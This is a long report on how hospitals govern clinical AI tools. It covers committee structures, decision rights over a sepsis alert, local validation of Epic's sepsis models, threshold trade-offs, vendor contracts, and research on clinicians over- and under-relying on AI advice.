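Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals separate the team that deploys a tool from the team that reviews it. The deployment team, which includes both owners, makes the case for the tool and documents its intended use, known risks, local test results, a monitoring plan and a substitute workflow in case the tool goes offline. The governance team examines this material, asks for more or proposes changes, and reports to the governance committee. The two teams should share no members if possible, because people who have spent months preparing a tool are badly placed to judge whether it is ready.

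Chang and colleagues compare such arrangements to the financial industry, where the staff who run an operation, the risk managers and the internal auditors each check its models. The comparison supports the general idea, but the advice is based on the experience of people who do this work, and neither paper shows that hospitals with separate teams harm fewer patients.

Joyce and colleagues also want ownership to last as long as the tool is in use. After launch, named people review the monitoring results and safety reports, manage new versions and make the final decisions about safety. A change to the tool may require another review. When an owner changes jobs, the hospital has to appoint a successor. Otherwise, a nurse who looks up the sepsis alert in the inventory may find the name of someone who left two years ago. Hospitals can assign monitoring to either team, as long as everyone knows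 which team is responsible.

### Choices in designing a committee

Bryan Health divides its review among five subgroups: clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each asks its own 12 questions, for a total of 60 in a full review. The subgroups' leaders first decide whether a proposal needs the full review, then combine the answers into a risk profile that helps the implementation team fix problems early. When Joyce and colleagues described this system in March 2026, Bryan was still defining how it would oversee tools after launch.

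Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* describes how UCI Health in Irvine, California, brings its decision-makers together in one committee. Vendors first complete a long questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias, and IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers check the answers. Proposals that pass go to the committee, which is led by Deepti Pandita, the chief medical information officer. Its members include the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers, lawyers and operational leaders. UCI also runs its own check on algorithms built into the record system, which would catch tools that never went through purchasing.

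Valley Health System in New Jersey has an advisory AI task force that assesses a product's risks and makes recommendations, and clinicians decide what to use. The system's chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review that this respects their independent authority. That is a good argument for advisory review of a dictation tool that a doctor picks for herself. But a sepsis alert reaches nurses who had no part in choosing it, so advisory review protects the authority of the physician who wants the alert and does little for the nurses. For tools that affect many wards, a committee with binding powers is worth the extra delay.

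According to IHI, either a new committee or an existing one can work. A quality committee already has staff, incident reports and access to senior leadership, but it may leave only ten minutes for AI at the end of its meetings. Kaiser's negotiators considered assigning AI to a successful task force on affordability but decided that its agenda was too full. They created a separate task force of five labor and five management members, which can only make recommendations. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 66% had a dedicated committee accountable for evaluating it and 56% relied on their clinical decision support committee, so at least a fifth used both.

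Executives who appoint a committee's clinicians can choose people who understand the software, but an appointee may hesitate to oppose the executive who chose her. Members elected by colleagues or chosen by a union are freer to object but may know less about AI. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that people should complete training and a competency assessment before they get the power to approve tools. This requirement, if anything, favors elections, because a hospital can train an elected member more easily than it can make an appointee independent.

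Bedside nurses know things about a tool that nursing executives may not. Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise told Hagland that a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs both a nurse informaticist and a triage nurse. The informaticist knows the path an alert takes through the record, and the triage nurse knows how it disrupts an assessment already under way.

The University of California's contract with its nurses guarantees them a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology, according to National Nurses United. The contract runs from November 2025 to January 2030 and covers 25,000 nurses, including those at UCI and at UC Davis, where Melissa Beebe worked (Becker's Hospital Review, *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*). A central role could mean a vote, a veto or a chance to comment, so a committee's charter still has to specify which.

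A committee seat can also come too late to influence whether a hospital adopts a tool. Kaiser's unions proposed joining its existing technology committees, but managers objected that these committees handle confidential and financial matters and need technical expertise. Both sides recognized that seats alone would not involve workers early enough, because many important conversations took place before workers heard about a new technology. The unions wanted to help define the problem a tool was meant to solve. Managers sometimes described the start of implementation planning as the earliest realistic point, and one worried that promising involvement "at inception" would produce grievances because nobody could define the term. But a hospital has normally chosen a tool by the time it plans implementation, so nurses who join then can improve an alert's wording, for example, but can't question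 whether the hospital needs the alert.

Nurses who join early can still be outvoted. If two of ten members are nurses, the others can approve an alert that both nurses consider unsafe. A veto would prevent this, but one stubborn or mistaken member could then block a tool that would catch patients with sepsis. England's clinical safety officer has a power between a vote and a veto: if she refuses to sign, managers must respond in writing. An American hospital could give its nursing and physician members the same power and let the chief medical officer overrule them by giving written reasons. Setting the approval thresholds before the test results arrive would also reduce disputes.

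The remaining choice is between central and departmental control. An expert interviewed for *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education* argues that the hospital must judge algorithms, because each of 30 departments will insist that its own algorithm matters. But radiologists usually know more about image-reading algorithms than a general committee does. IHI recommends central coordination with local accountability. In practice, the committee could keep the inventory and set minimum requirements while radiology runs its own tools. But no single department could sensibly control a sepsis alert that goes to every ward.

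### How committees fail

Some committees approve a tool and then do not keep track of it. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analyzed, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored or evaluated tools after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their tools. The usual respondent was the chief information officer, who may define monitoring differently from a ward nurse. A quarter of the hospitals said that four entities were accountable for evaluating these tools. This may make evaluation more thorough, or each entity may assume that another is doing it.

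Many committees also have little money. The market research firm Black Book Research surveyed leaders at 182 hospitals (*U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, 2025). The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 IT, quality and safety budgets on AI governance and safety. The figure was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals (Advisory Board, 2025). For a small hospital with $5 million in these budgets, 2.3% is $115,000, or about one salary. Only 22% of hospitals were highly confident that they could give regulators or insurers a complete, auditable explanation of an AI tool within 30 days.

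In a 2025 survey of health system finance chiefs, 70% reported having some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. That category is broad, and only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools.

A committee can also include the people who want the tool. Pandita says that at UCI, everyone responsible for using, implementing, maintaining or governing a tool has a seat on the committee. These members know the tool, but some may have spent a year arguing for it. Having separate teams propose and approve tools would solve this problem. A hospital with too few staff for separate teams can have the sponsor present the tool, answer questions and leave before the vote.

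Even a well-funded, independent committee will miss problems if it hears only from executives. Kaiser has more than 3,500 teams in which frontline workers and managers, often with doctors, meet regularly to improve care. Its AI agreement calls for these teams to suggest uses for AI, but the negotiators couldn't agree on who would carry the suggestions up to the national task force. A nurse with a complaint about an existing tool needs a more direct route. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-down button for outputs that look wrong. It is quick enough to use during a shift, but it helps only if someone reads the results.

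### What a small hospital can do

Half of the critical access hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive AI, and few of them are likely to employ a data scientist. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) offers a five-level scale designed partly for such hospitals. The scale is based on a review of published governance frameworks, so a hospital at a high level has the recommended structures, which may or may not make its patients safer.

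At Level 1, existing leaders make the decisions, the hospital buys only validated commercial tools, and it learns about problems when users report them. Level 2, the suggested minimum for any hospital using AI, adds a basic committee with clinical and IT members, written criteria for choosing vendors, structured testing and regular performance reviews. Level 3 adds a data science team, a named body with decision rights, local validation that includes fairness checks, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. A hospital can rank no higher than its weakest area, so a hospital with an excellent committee but no live monitoring cannot reach Level 3.

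Hospitals should define decision rights early, since they don't need a data scientist to write down who may switch off an alert. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) argues that explicit ownership and the authority to restrict or stop a tool should be nonnegotiable, whatever the hospital's size or resources.

A small hospital could put AI on its quality committee's agenda and invite a ward nurse, a physician and someone from IT to those discussions. It could start with small pilots among interested clinicians, as WakeMed in Raleigh, North Carolina, does. Jason La Marca, the chief medical information officer at Mission Community Hospital in Los Angeles, asks what problem a tool would solve, where its data come from, and whether clinicians can "accept, reject or modify" its suggestions. A hospital doesn't need a statistician to ask these questions. If nobody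 has time to be responsible for a tool, the hospital is better off not buying it.

### Who may change the sepsis alert

The hypothetical hospital with 1,000 admissions a month could divide authority over its sepsis alert like this:

| Decision | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Override the alert for one patient | The nurse or physician caring for the patient | A nurse informs the physician but doesn't need approval |
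| Change the threshold | The governance committee, on the clinical owner's proposal | Ward staff see the expected number of alerts and comment first |
| Approve an update | Both owners for minor fixes; the committee if the model or its inputs change | The vendor gives notice and installs nothing without approval |
| Pause the alert overnight | The night nursing supervisor or the physician on call, either one alone | Wards screen patients by hand; both owners get an explanation by morning |
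| Restart the alert | The clinical owner, once the technical owner has dealt with the fault; the committee if a patient came to harm | The person who paused it receives written reasons |

The committee should set the alert's threshold with bedside nurses present, rather than leave it to IT staff as a technical setting. Suppose that lowering the threshold raised the alert's sensitivity from 80% to 90% and cut its specificity from 90% to 80%. The alert would catch 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis each month, up from 40, and false alerts would double from 95 to 190. Whether finding five more patients justifies 95 more false alerts depends on how much harm an early alert prevents and how much other work the nurses would have to drop.

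A software update can change the same numbers even if no one adjusts the threshold. Ngwu advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use. Without one, staff who notice a jump in alerts may not be able to tell whether the patients or the software changed.

Pausing the alert requires fewer people because a mistaken pause does less harm. If alerts arrive evenly through the day, three 12-hour nights produce about two correct alerts and five false ones. A one-night pause would miss fewer than one correct alert on average, and staff screening by hand may catch that patient anyway. Leaving a badly malfunctioning alert on until the committee meets could do much more harm. Because the supervisor might switch off a working alert that annoys her staff, she has to explain the pause to both owners by morning.

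## Testing a tool on local patients before clinicians rely on it

How far a nurse should trust a sepsis alert depends on how often the tool has been right about patients like hers. The vendor's figures come from patients at other hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a study of nine American hospitals. Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is hard to tell apart from very sick patients' other problems. The study suggests that an oncology nurse needs figures from her own unit, though it compared whole hospitals and so doesn't prove that Melissa Beebe's alert was less reliable because her patient had leukemia.

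Local validation means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients. A hospital can run the tool on past records, then on live data with the output hidden, then on a few wards, before its governance committee votes on approval. Clinicians take part in each step, and the hospital can let them stop the process at any point.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built its first sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong, who later led the four-system study of the second version, then tested the first version with colleagues at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered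 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations.

Epic's model had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. This means that if we compared a random hospitalization with sepsis to a random one without, the model would give the one with sepsis a higher score about 63% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

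Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold reduces false positives in any such model, but it cannot improve the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A hospital reading Epic's figures could easily have missed that difference.

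Tuttle and colleagues note that other outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests of five Epic models, including some that predict outcomes other than sepsis, such as readmission and missed appointments, and found lower and more variable performance than Epic had reported.

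The first sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, which was likely a flaw. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's prediction could be counted as correct when a doctor had already acted on the same suspicion. The second version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

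In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the second version outperformed the first at all four health systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the first version's positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%, roughly half that of the second. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

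### Testing on past records

Retrospective validation means running a tool on past patients' records and comparing its output with what happened to them, which puts no patient at risk. The hypothetical hospital with 1,000 admissions a month could use last year's 12,000 admissions, about 600 of them with sepsis.

Clinicians first have to decide what counts as a correct answer. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened around the time staff took cultures and started antibiotics. This definition is practical, but it leaves out patients with sepsis whom staff never treated for it, and an alert could help those patients most.

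Imaging tests have a similar problem when they treat the radiologist's report as the truth. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes 11 selected cases in which a tool flagged rib fractures that the X-ray reports did not mention. CT scans confirmed 7 of them, so the test had counted correct findings as errors. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, however, a tool's results differed from the reports on 546 of 650 scans, and a thoracic radiologist who reviewed the differences agreed with the report in all but two. A hospital can't tell from the number of disagreements alone whether the tool or the report is usually right.

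Published studies may also have tested these tools with the wrong users. NICE, the body that evaluates health technologies for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, found that none of the key studies of fracture detection tools took place in British urgent care, where emergency staff usually read the X-rays. Some studies tested the tools with radiologists instead. A clinical expert also told NICE that some studies had included the software's own result in the standard used to judge it.

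Clinicians should name the groups of patients they worry about, such as those on dialysis, and ask for separate results for each. These groups will often be small. If 30 of last year's 600 sepsis patients also had leukemia and the tool flagged 24 of them, its sensitivity in that group would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. The hospital should report that range, since a nurse who knows the estimate is uncertain has good reason to rely more on her own assessment.

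Anyone judging a tool by its test results should also ask which patients the test left out. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives no dependable score in the first hour of care until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining sepsis patients caught only about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

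The Royal College of Radiologists, the British professional body, recommends in *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) that a clinically led group develop the plan for an AI project. Such a group could refuse to continue at this first step if the test used a definition its members reject or left out patients they treat every day.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, a tool runs on live data, but the clinicians giving care do not see its output. This can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a lab result in last year's record may have arrived an hour after the patient got worse, too late for a live tool to use. A tool can also stop working. While the rib fracture tool was running in parallel with normal care in spring 2023, an overloaded processor shut it down for 14 days, during which the hospital took 3,610 X-ray studies. Staff who had come to rely on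 it would have needed a backup.

Silent mode also prevents a tool from influencing its own test. A nurse who sees an alert may take cultures, and a physician may order antibiotics to be safe. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, those orders help classify the patient as having sepsis, so a false alert can count as correct. The four health systems could not run a fully silent test because they already depended on sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues instead compared sepsis rates before and after the second version arrived and found no significant difference, which makes a large distortion less likely. A hospital in the same position could run the new model silently while the old one keeps alerting, though the old alerts would still affect what staff order.

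During the silent test, a nurse and a physician who are not treating the patients should review samples of alerts and missed cases. Joyce and colleagues recommend comparing a tool with current clinical judgment where possible. If nurses already call the physician before the alert would have appeared, the alert will mostly add work.

The hospital also has to decide what reviewers do if a hidden alert points to a patient who looks seriously ill and untreated. They should call the ward, even though this spoils a data point, because the patient's life matters more. When the test ends, the hospital could require both the tool's clinical owner and a nurse from the affected wards to sign before anyone turns on the display.

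### Choosing a threshold

The silent test gives the hospital the figures it needs to set the alert threshold. The table shows three possible settings for the hypothetical hospital, where 50 of the 1,000 patients admitted each month have sepsis.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Total alerts | Positive predictive value | Sepsis patients with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
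| Low threshold | 90% | 80% | 45 | 190 | 235 | 19% | 5 |
| Current threshold | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% | 10 |
| High threshold | 60% | 96% | 30 | 38 | 68 | 44% | 20 |

Moving from the current threshold to the high one would halve the number of alerts, from 135 to 68, and nearly half of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the number of sepsis patients with no alert would double from 10 to 20. The hospital would avoid 57 false alerts, or about six for each extra patient missed. Moving from the current threshold to the low one would add 19 false alerts for each extra patient found.

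Bedside clinicians can help the committee weigh these ratios, because they know how long a false alert takes to handle and whether staff would recognize most of the extra 10 patients without an alert. If each false alert takes a nurse 20 minutes, the high threshold would free 19 hours of nursing time a month. On a well-staffed ward, saving those hours may not justify the risk of missing patients.

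Staff behavior can also cancel the benefit of a sensitive setting. If nurses grew tired of false alerts and dismissed a quarter of the correct ones at the current threshold, they would act on 30 patients, the same number that the high threshold would flag.

A hospital also can't rely on another hospital's results. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the tool had the same 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but its positive predictive value there was only 20%, because fewer than 2% of the patients counted had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also simulated blocking repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced alerts at every site, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

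### Mistakes that clinicians and tools share

An accurate tool may still fail to catch the cases that clinicians get wrong. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compared a fracture detection tool with radiologists who could consult it. The tool and the radiologists disagreed in 144 of 1,143 cases. The tool found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the tool missed. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.1% for the tool and 93.4% for the radiologists, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown that they missed different fractures.

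The tool made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76. These add up to 144, the total number of disagreements, so the study recorded no case that both got wrong. There may have been none, or nobody may have found them, because a fracture that both miss produces no disagreement to investigate.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a paired-error audit to find such cases before a hospital adopts a language model. A clinician records her diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. Staff run a fixed version of the model on the same information, then score both answers against a standard chosen in advance. Each case has one of four outcomes, shown here with the numbers from the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases:

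| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | Shared success: 845 | Model-only error: 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | Clinician-only error: 80 | Shared error: 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, which is the double-fault rate. If their errors were independent, this rate would be 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%. The actual rate is 2.1 times that, so they fail on the same patients more often than they would by chance.

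There are good reasons to expect the model and the clinician to make mistakes on the same cases. Some cases are hard for everyone, and a model trained on text by clinicians may learn their bad habits. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment on 27 independently written versions of a computer program, which failed together far more often than chance would predict. A model can also copy the clinician directly. In 58 cases sampled from a recent trial, a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. The audit therefore keeps the two answers separate.

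In the paper's example of a go/no-go rule, a hospital rejects a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The hospital sets a stricter limit for cases where serious harm is possible. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital must review more cases or restrict the model's use.

This audit needs a large number of cases. With 1,000 cases, even a model whose errors were independent of the clinician's would pass only 3% of the time. Such a model would typically share about seven errors with the clinician, but the interval is so wide that it could pass only with two or fewer. With 20,000 cases, it would still pass only 60% of the time. The hypothetical hospital would need 20 months of admissions to collect that many, and experts would have to judge every case.

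The rule may also be too strict. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so a hospital that rejected it would lose 80 chances to catch a mistake. How clinicians use the advice determines whether those chances outweigh the 60 cases that only the model gets wrong. A clinician who always followed the model would make 75 errors instead of 95. One who followed it only when it was right would make 15, and one who followed it only when it was wrong would make 155. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. The audit is still a proposal, and they know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own cases.

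### Pilot and approval

In a limited pilot, clinicians on a few wards use the tool for a fixed period. A pilot on a surgical ward would probably underestimate the burden of alerts on emergency nurses, because alerts at all four systems in the 2026 sepsis study were most frequent just after admission. The hospital should decide beforehand which results would end the pilot. Nurses on the pilot wards could have the power to suspend it until the tool's owners respond to a safety concern.

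*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist of preparations that George Eliot Hospital in Nuneaton, England, had failed to make. The hospital developed the checklist from its experience with a fracture detection tool and an AI-supported prostate MRI pathway. The checklist is based partly on a study of disagreements between clinicians and the fracture tool. The paper does not say how many disagreements there were, but it reports that staff had no clear way to escalate them and that automation bias appeared in borderline cases. If disagreements were as common as in the trauma study, at about one case in eight, staff would have often needed a way to escalate them.

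The team scored both projects on how much of each part of the checklist was in place when the tool went live or the pilot began:

| Part of the checklist | Fracture tool | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the tool's use | 86% | 71% |
| Clinical safety and accountability | 86% | 71% |
| Local validation and performance | 67% | 50% |
| Staff readiness and human factors | 60% | 40% |
| Operational and technical integration | 80% | 60% |
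| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Procurement, liability and financial risk | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring, evaluation and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

The hospital had finished its information governance work but had done much less on training, local testing and rules for stopping a tool, all of which clinicians need to challenge one. The scores are rough. The hospital's own team assigned them using a checklist drawn from the same two projects, so the team was bound to find the gaps it already knew about. Nobody has yet shown that hospitals with higher scores have fewer problems.

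The clinical lead for the affected department is supposed to complete the checklist with advice from safety, nursing and IT staff. Disagreements they can't settle go to the hospital's safety or digital governance group.

When a hospital committee is deciding whether to approve a tool, a clinician's veto is easiest to defend if it is based on missing evidence. A nurse on the committee could block a sepsis alert because nobody had tested it on dialysis patients, or because there was no rule for when to stop using it. The tool's supporters could then lift the veto by running the test or writing the rule, so one stubborn member could not block a useful tool for long.

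### What the contract should secure

A hospital has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. Amoei and colleagues recommend making the purchase conditional on access to logs and a signed document describing how the tool fails. The contract should secure at least four things:

- **Logs.** The hospital needs a record of each output, with the time and software version, so that it can compare the tool's answers with clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes.
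- **Notice of updates.** Joyce and colleagues want vendors to disclose updates and highlight any that may affect safety. This includes updates that add AI to a product the hospital already uses.
- **The right to test silently.** The hospital should be able to do this before launch and again before switching to a major new version.
- **Known failure modes.** For an image reader, these might include blurred scans. For a language model, they might include invented references or different answers to the same question.

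The contract should also say how the hospital can end it and remove the tool. George Eliot's procurement scores were fairly high, but neither project had a plan for this.

### What to tell clinicians before first use

Duke Health trains users on a tool's known risks and how to report problems before they start using it. For high-risk tools, Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could require a formal credential. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* makes companies responsible for training staff on their software. A company can explain how to use the software, but the hospital has to supply its own test results. Training also has to reach every shift, since George Eliot Hospital found that staff confidence in the fracture tool varied between shifts.

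Before the sepsis alert goes live at the hypothetical hospital, nurses could receive a single page with these points:

- About 3 in 10 alerts are correct.
- The tool gives no alert for 1 in 5 patients with sepsis, so a patient with no alert may still have it.
- The hospital has tested the tool on only 30 patients with both leukemia and sepsis, so its accuracy for them is uncertain.
- A nurse may override an alert without approval but must inform the physician.
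- The clinical owner takes reports of problems, and the night nursing supervisor can pause the alert.

If the hospital uses Epic's second version, the page should also include a note that scores are unreliable until the blood count is back. It should show a date and the software version, because a new threshold, an update or drift in the tool's performance could make the figures wrong.

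## How well clinicians judge AI advice, and whether they should have the final say

A nurse who knows that 3 in 10 sepsis alerts are correct still has to decide whether to act on a particular alert. She can make a mistake by following a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one. Studies that report only clinicians' average accuracy with AI do not show how often each error occurs. A tool can raise average accuracy while leading some clinicians to abandon correct answers, and clinicians can ignore it in many cases where it is right.

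### Following wrong advice

Doctors trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three other physicians, who didn't know which version each participant had received, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed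 next steps.

Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Automation bias probably doesn't explain all of it, because even a physician who caught every planted error would have lacked the good advice that the other group got on the same cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate that loss from the harm done by the bad advice. It does show that the training wasn't enough, but not how much it helped, because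 everyone had it.

Unlike the Pakistani trial, a Spanish simulation measured how often physicians made the AI's errors without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. Much of what looks like obedience to AI is therefore the physician and the tool making the same mistake on a misleading case. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and one of the three authors works for the vendor. Overall,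 the assistant helped physicians, who included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.

Earlier studies of medical imaging found automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased tool cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

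Recent pathology studies look much less alarming. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. That rate is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other specialties.

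Because the experts gave numbers, Rosbach and colleagues could also study how far the AI pulled them. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

The weight an expert gives to advice ranges from 0, if she ignores it, to 1, if she adopts it fully. An expert who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% has a weight of 0.5. People usually give advice a weight of about 0.3, but in a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI, the average was 0.54. In a related statistical model of the pathology data, the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Time limits did not make the harmful switches more common, but they made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

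*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another pathology trial, in which eight pathologists judged 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it. This gain of 8.5 percentage points already accounts for any cases they got wrong because of the AI.

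### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count, as a dermatology study shows. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

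Physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. That rate is low mostly because the AI was usually right, so physicians had few chances to abandon a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. They had 48 such chances and gave in on 17 of them, or 35%. The 7% in pathology probably also depends on the AI's accuracy.

The trial in Pakistan deliberately included bad advice in half of one group's cases. A hospital that knew its diagnostic tool was wrong that often would stop using it. With a better tool, clinicians would follow fewer wrong recommendations in total, although they might check less carefully and catch a smaller share of the errors.

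The tasks also differ. A pathologist can look at the cells and move partway toward the AI's estimate, so a bad suggestion may do only limited harm. A physician choosing a diagnosis usually accepts or rejects the suggestion outright. Physicians are also more likely to accept an error that looks convincing. In the dermatology study, when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

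The effect of low stakes is harder to judge. Nobody in these experiments could harm a patient, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. But they also had no ringing phones or other patients waiting. Participants in the trial in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case, more than a nurse usually gets for a sepsis alert. If anything, the pathology results on time limits suggest that mistakes would be worse on a busy ward than in the laboratory.

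### Rejecting right advice

In the dermatology study, unwarranted rejection cost more correct answers than automation bias. The published figures imply these counts for the 736 decisions, before physicians saw the AI's answer:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

The AI could have corrected the physician in 171 decisions. Physicians accepted the correction in 110 of these and rejected it in 61. By comparison, they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 17 times. The AI alone was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who always copied it would have beaten the 82.6% that physicians achieved using their own judgment. A physician who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 94%.

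Those answers came from Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the best model available. In separate tests by Chanda and colleagues, the same system scored about 93% on dermatology questions when it ran on GPT-5. Physicians who were equally skeptical of a stronger model would reject more good advice.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through up to six diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

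Many of the physicians may never have seen GPT-4's best answer, so the result doesn't necessarily show that they ignored better advice. The researchers refined the prompt for GPT-4's solo runs, while the physicians had to write their own. More than half of the participants had used a language model less than once a month or not at all. The solo result was also a secondary analysis of three runs on six cases, and GPT-4's advantage over physicians without AI could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The dermatology study is better evidence that physicians wrongly reject AI advice, because every physician in it saw the AI's answer before deciding.

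*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarizes an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was greatest in decision-making tasks. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes a similar analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which AI also helped clinicians, but clinicians and AI together rarely reached their full potential. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

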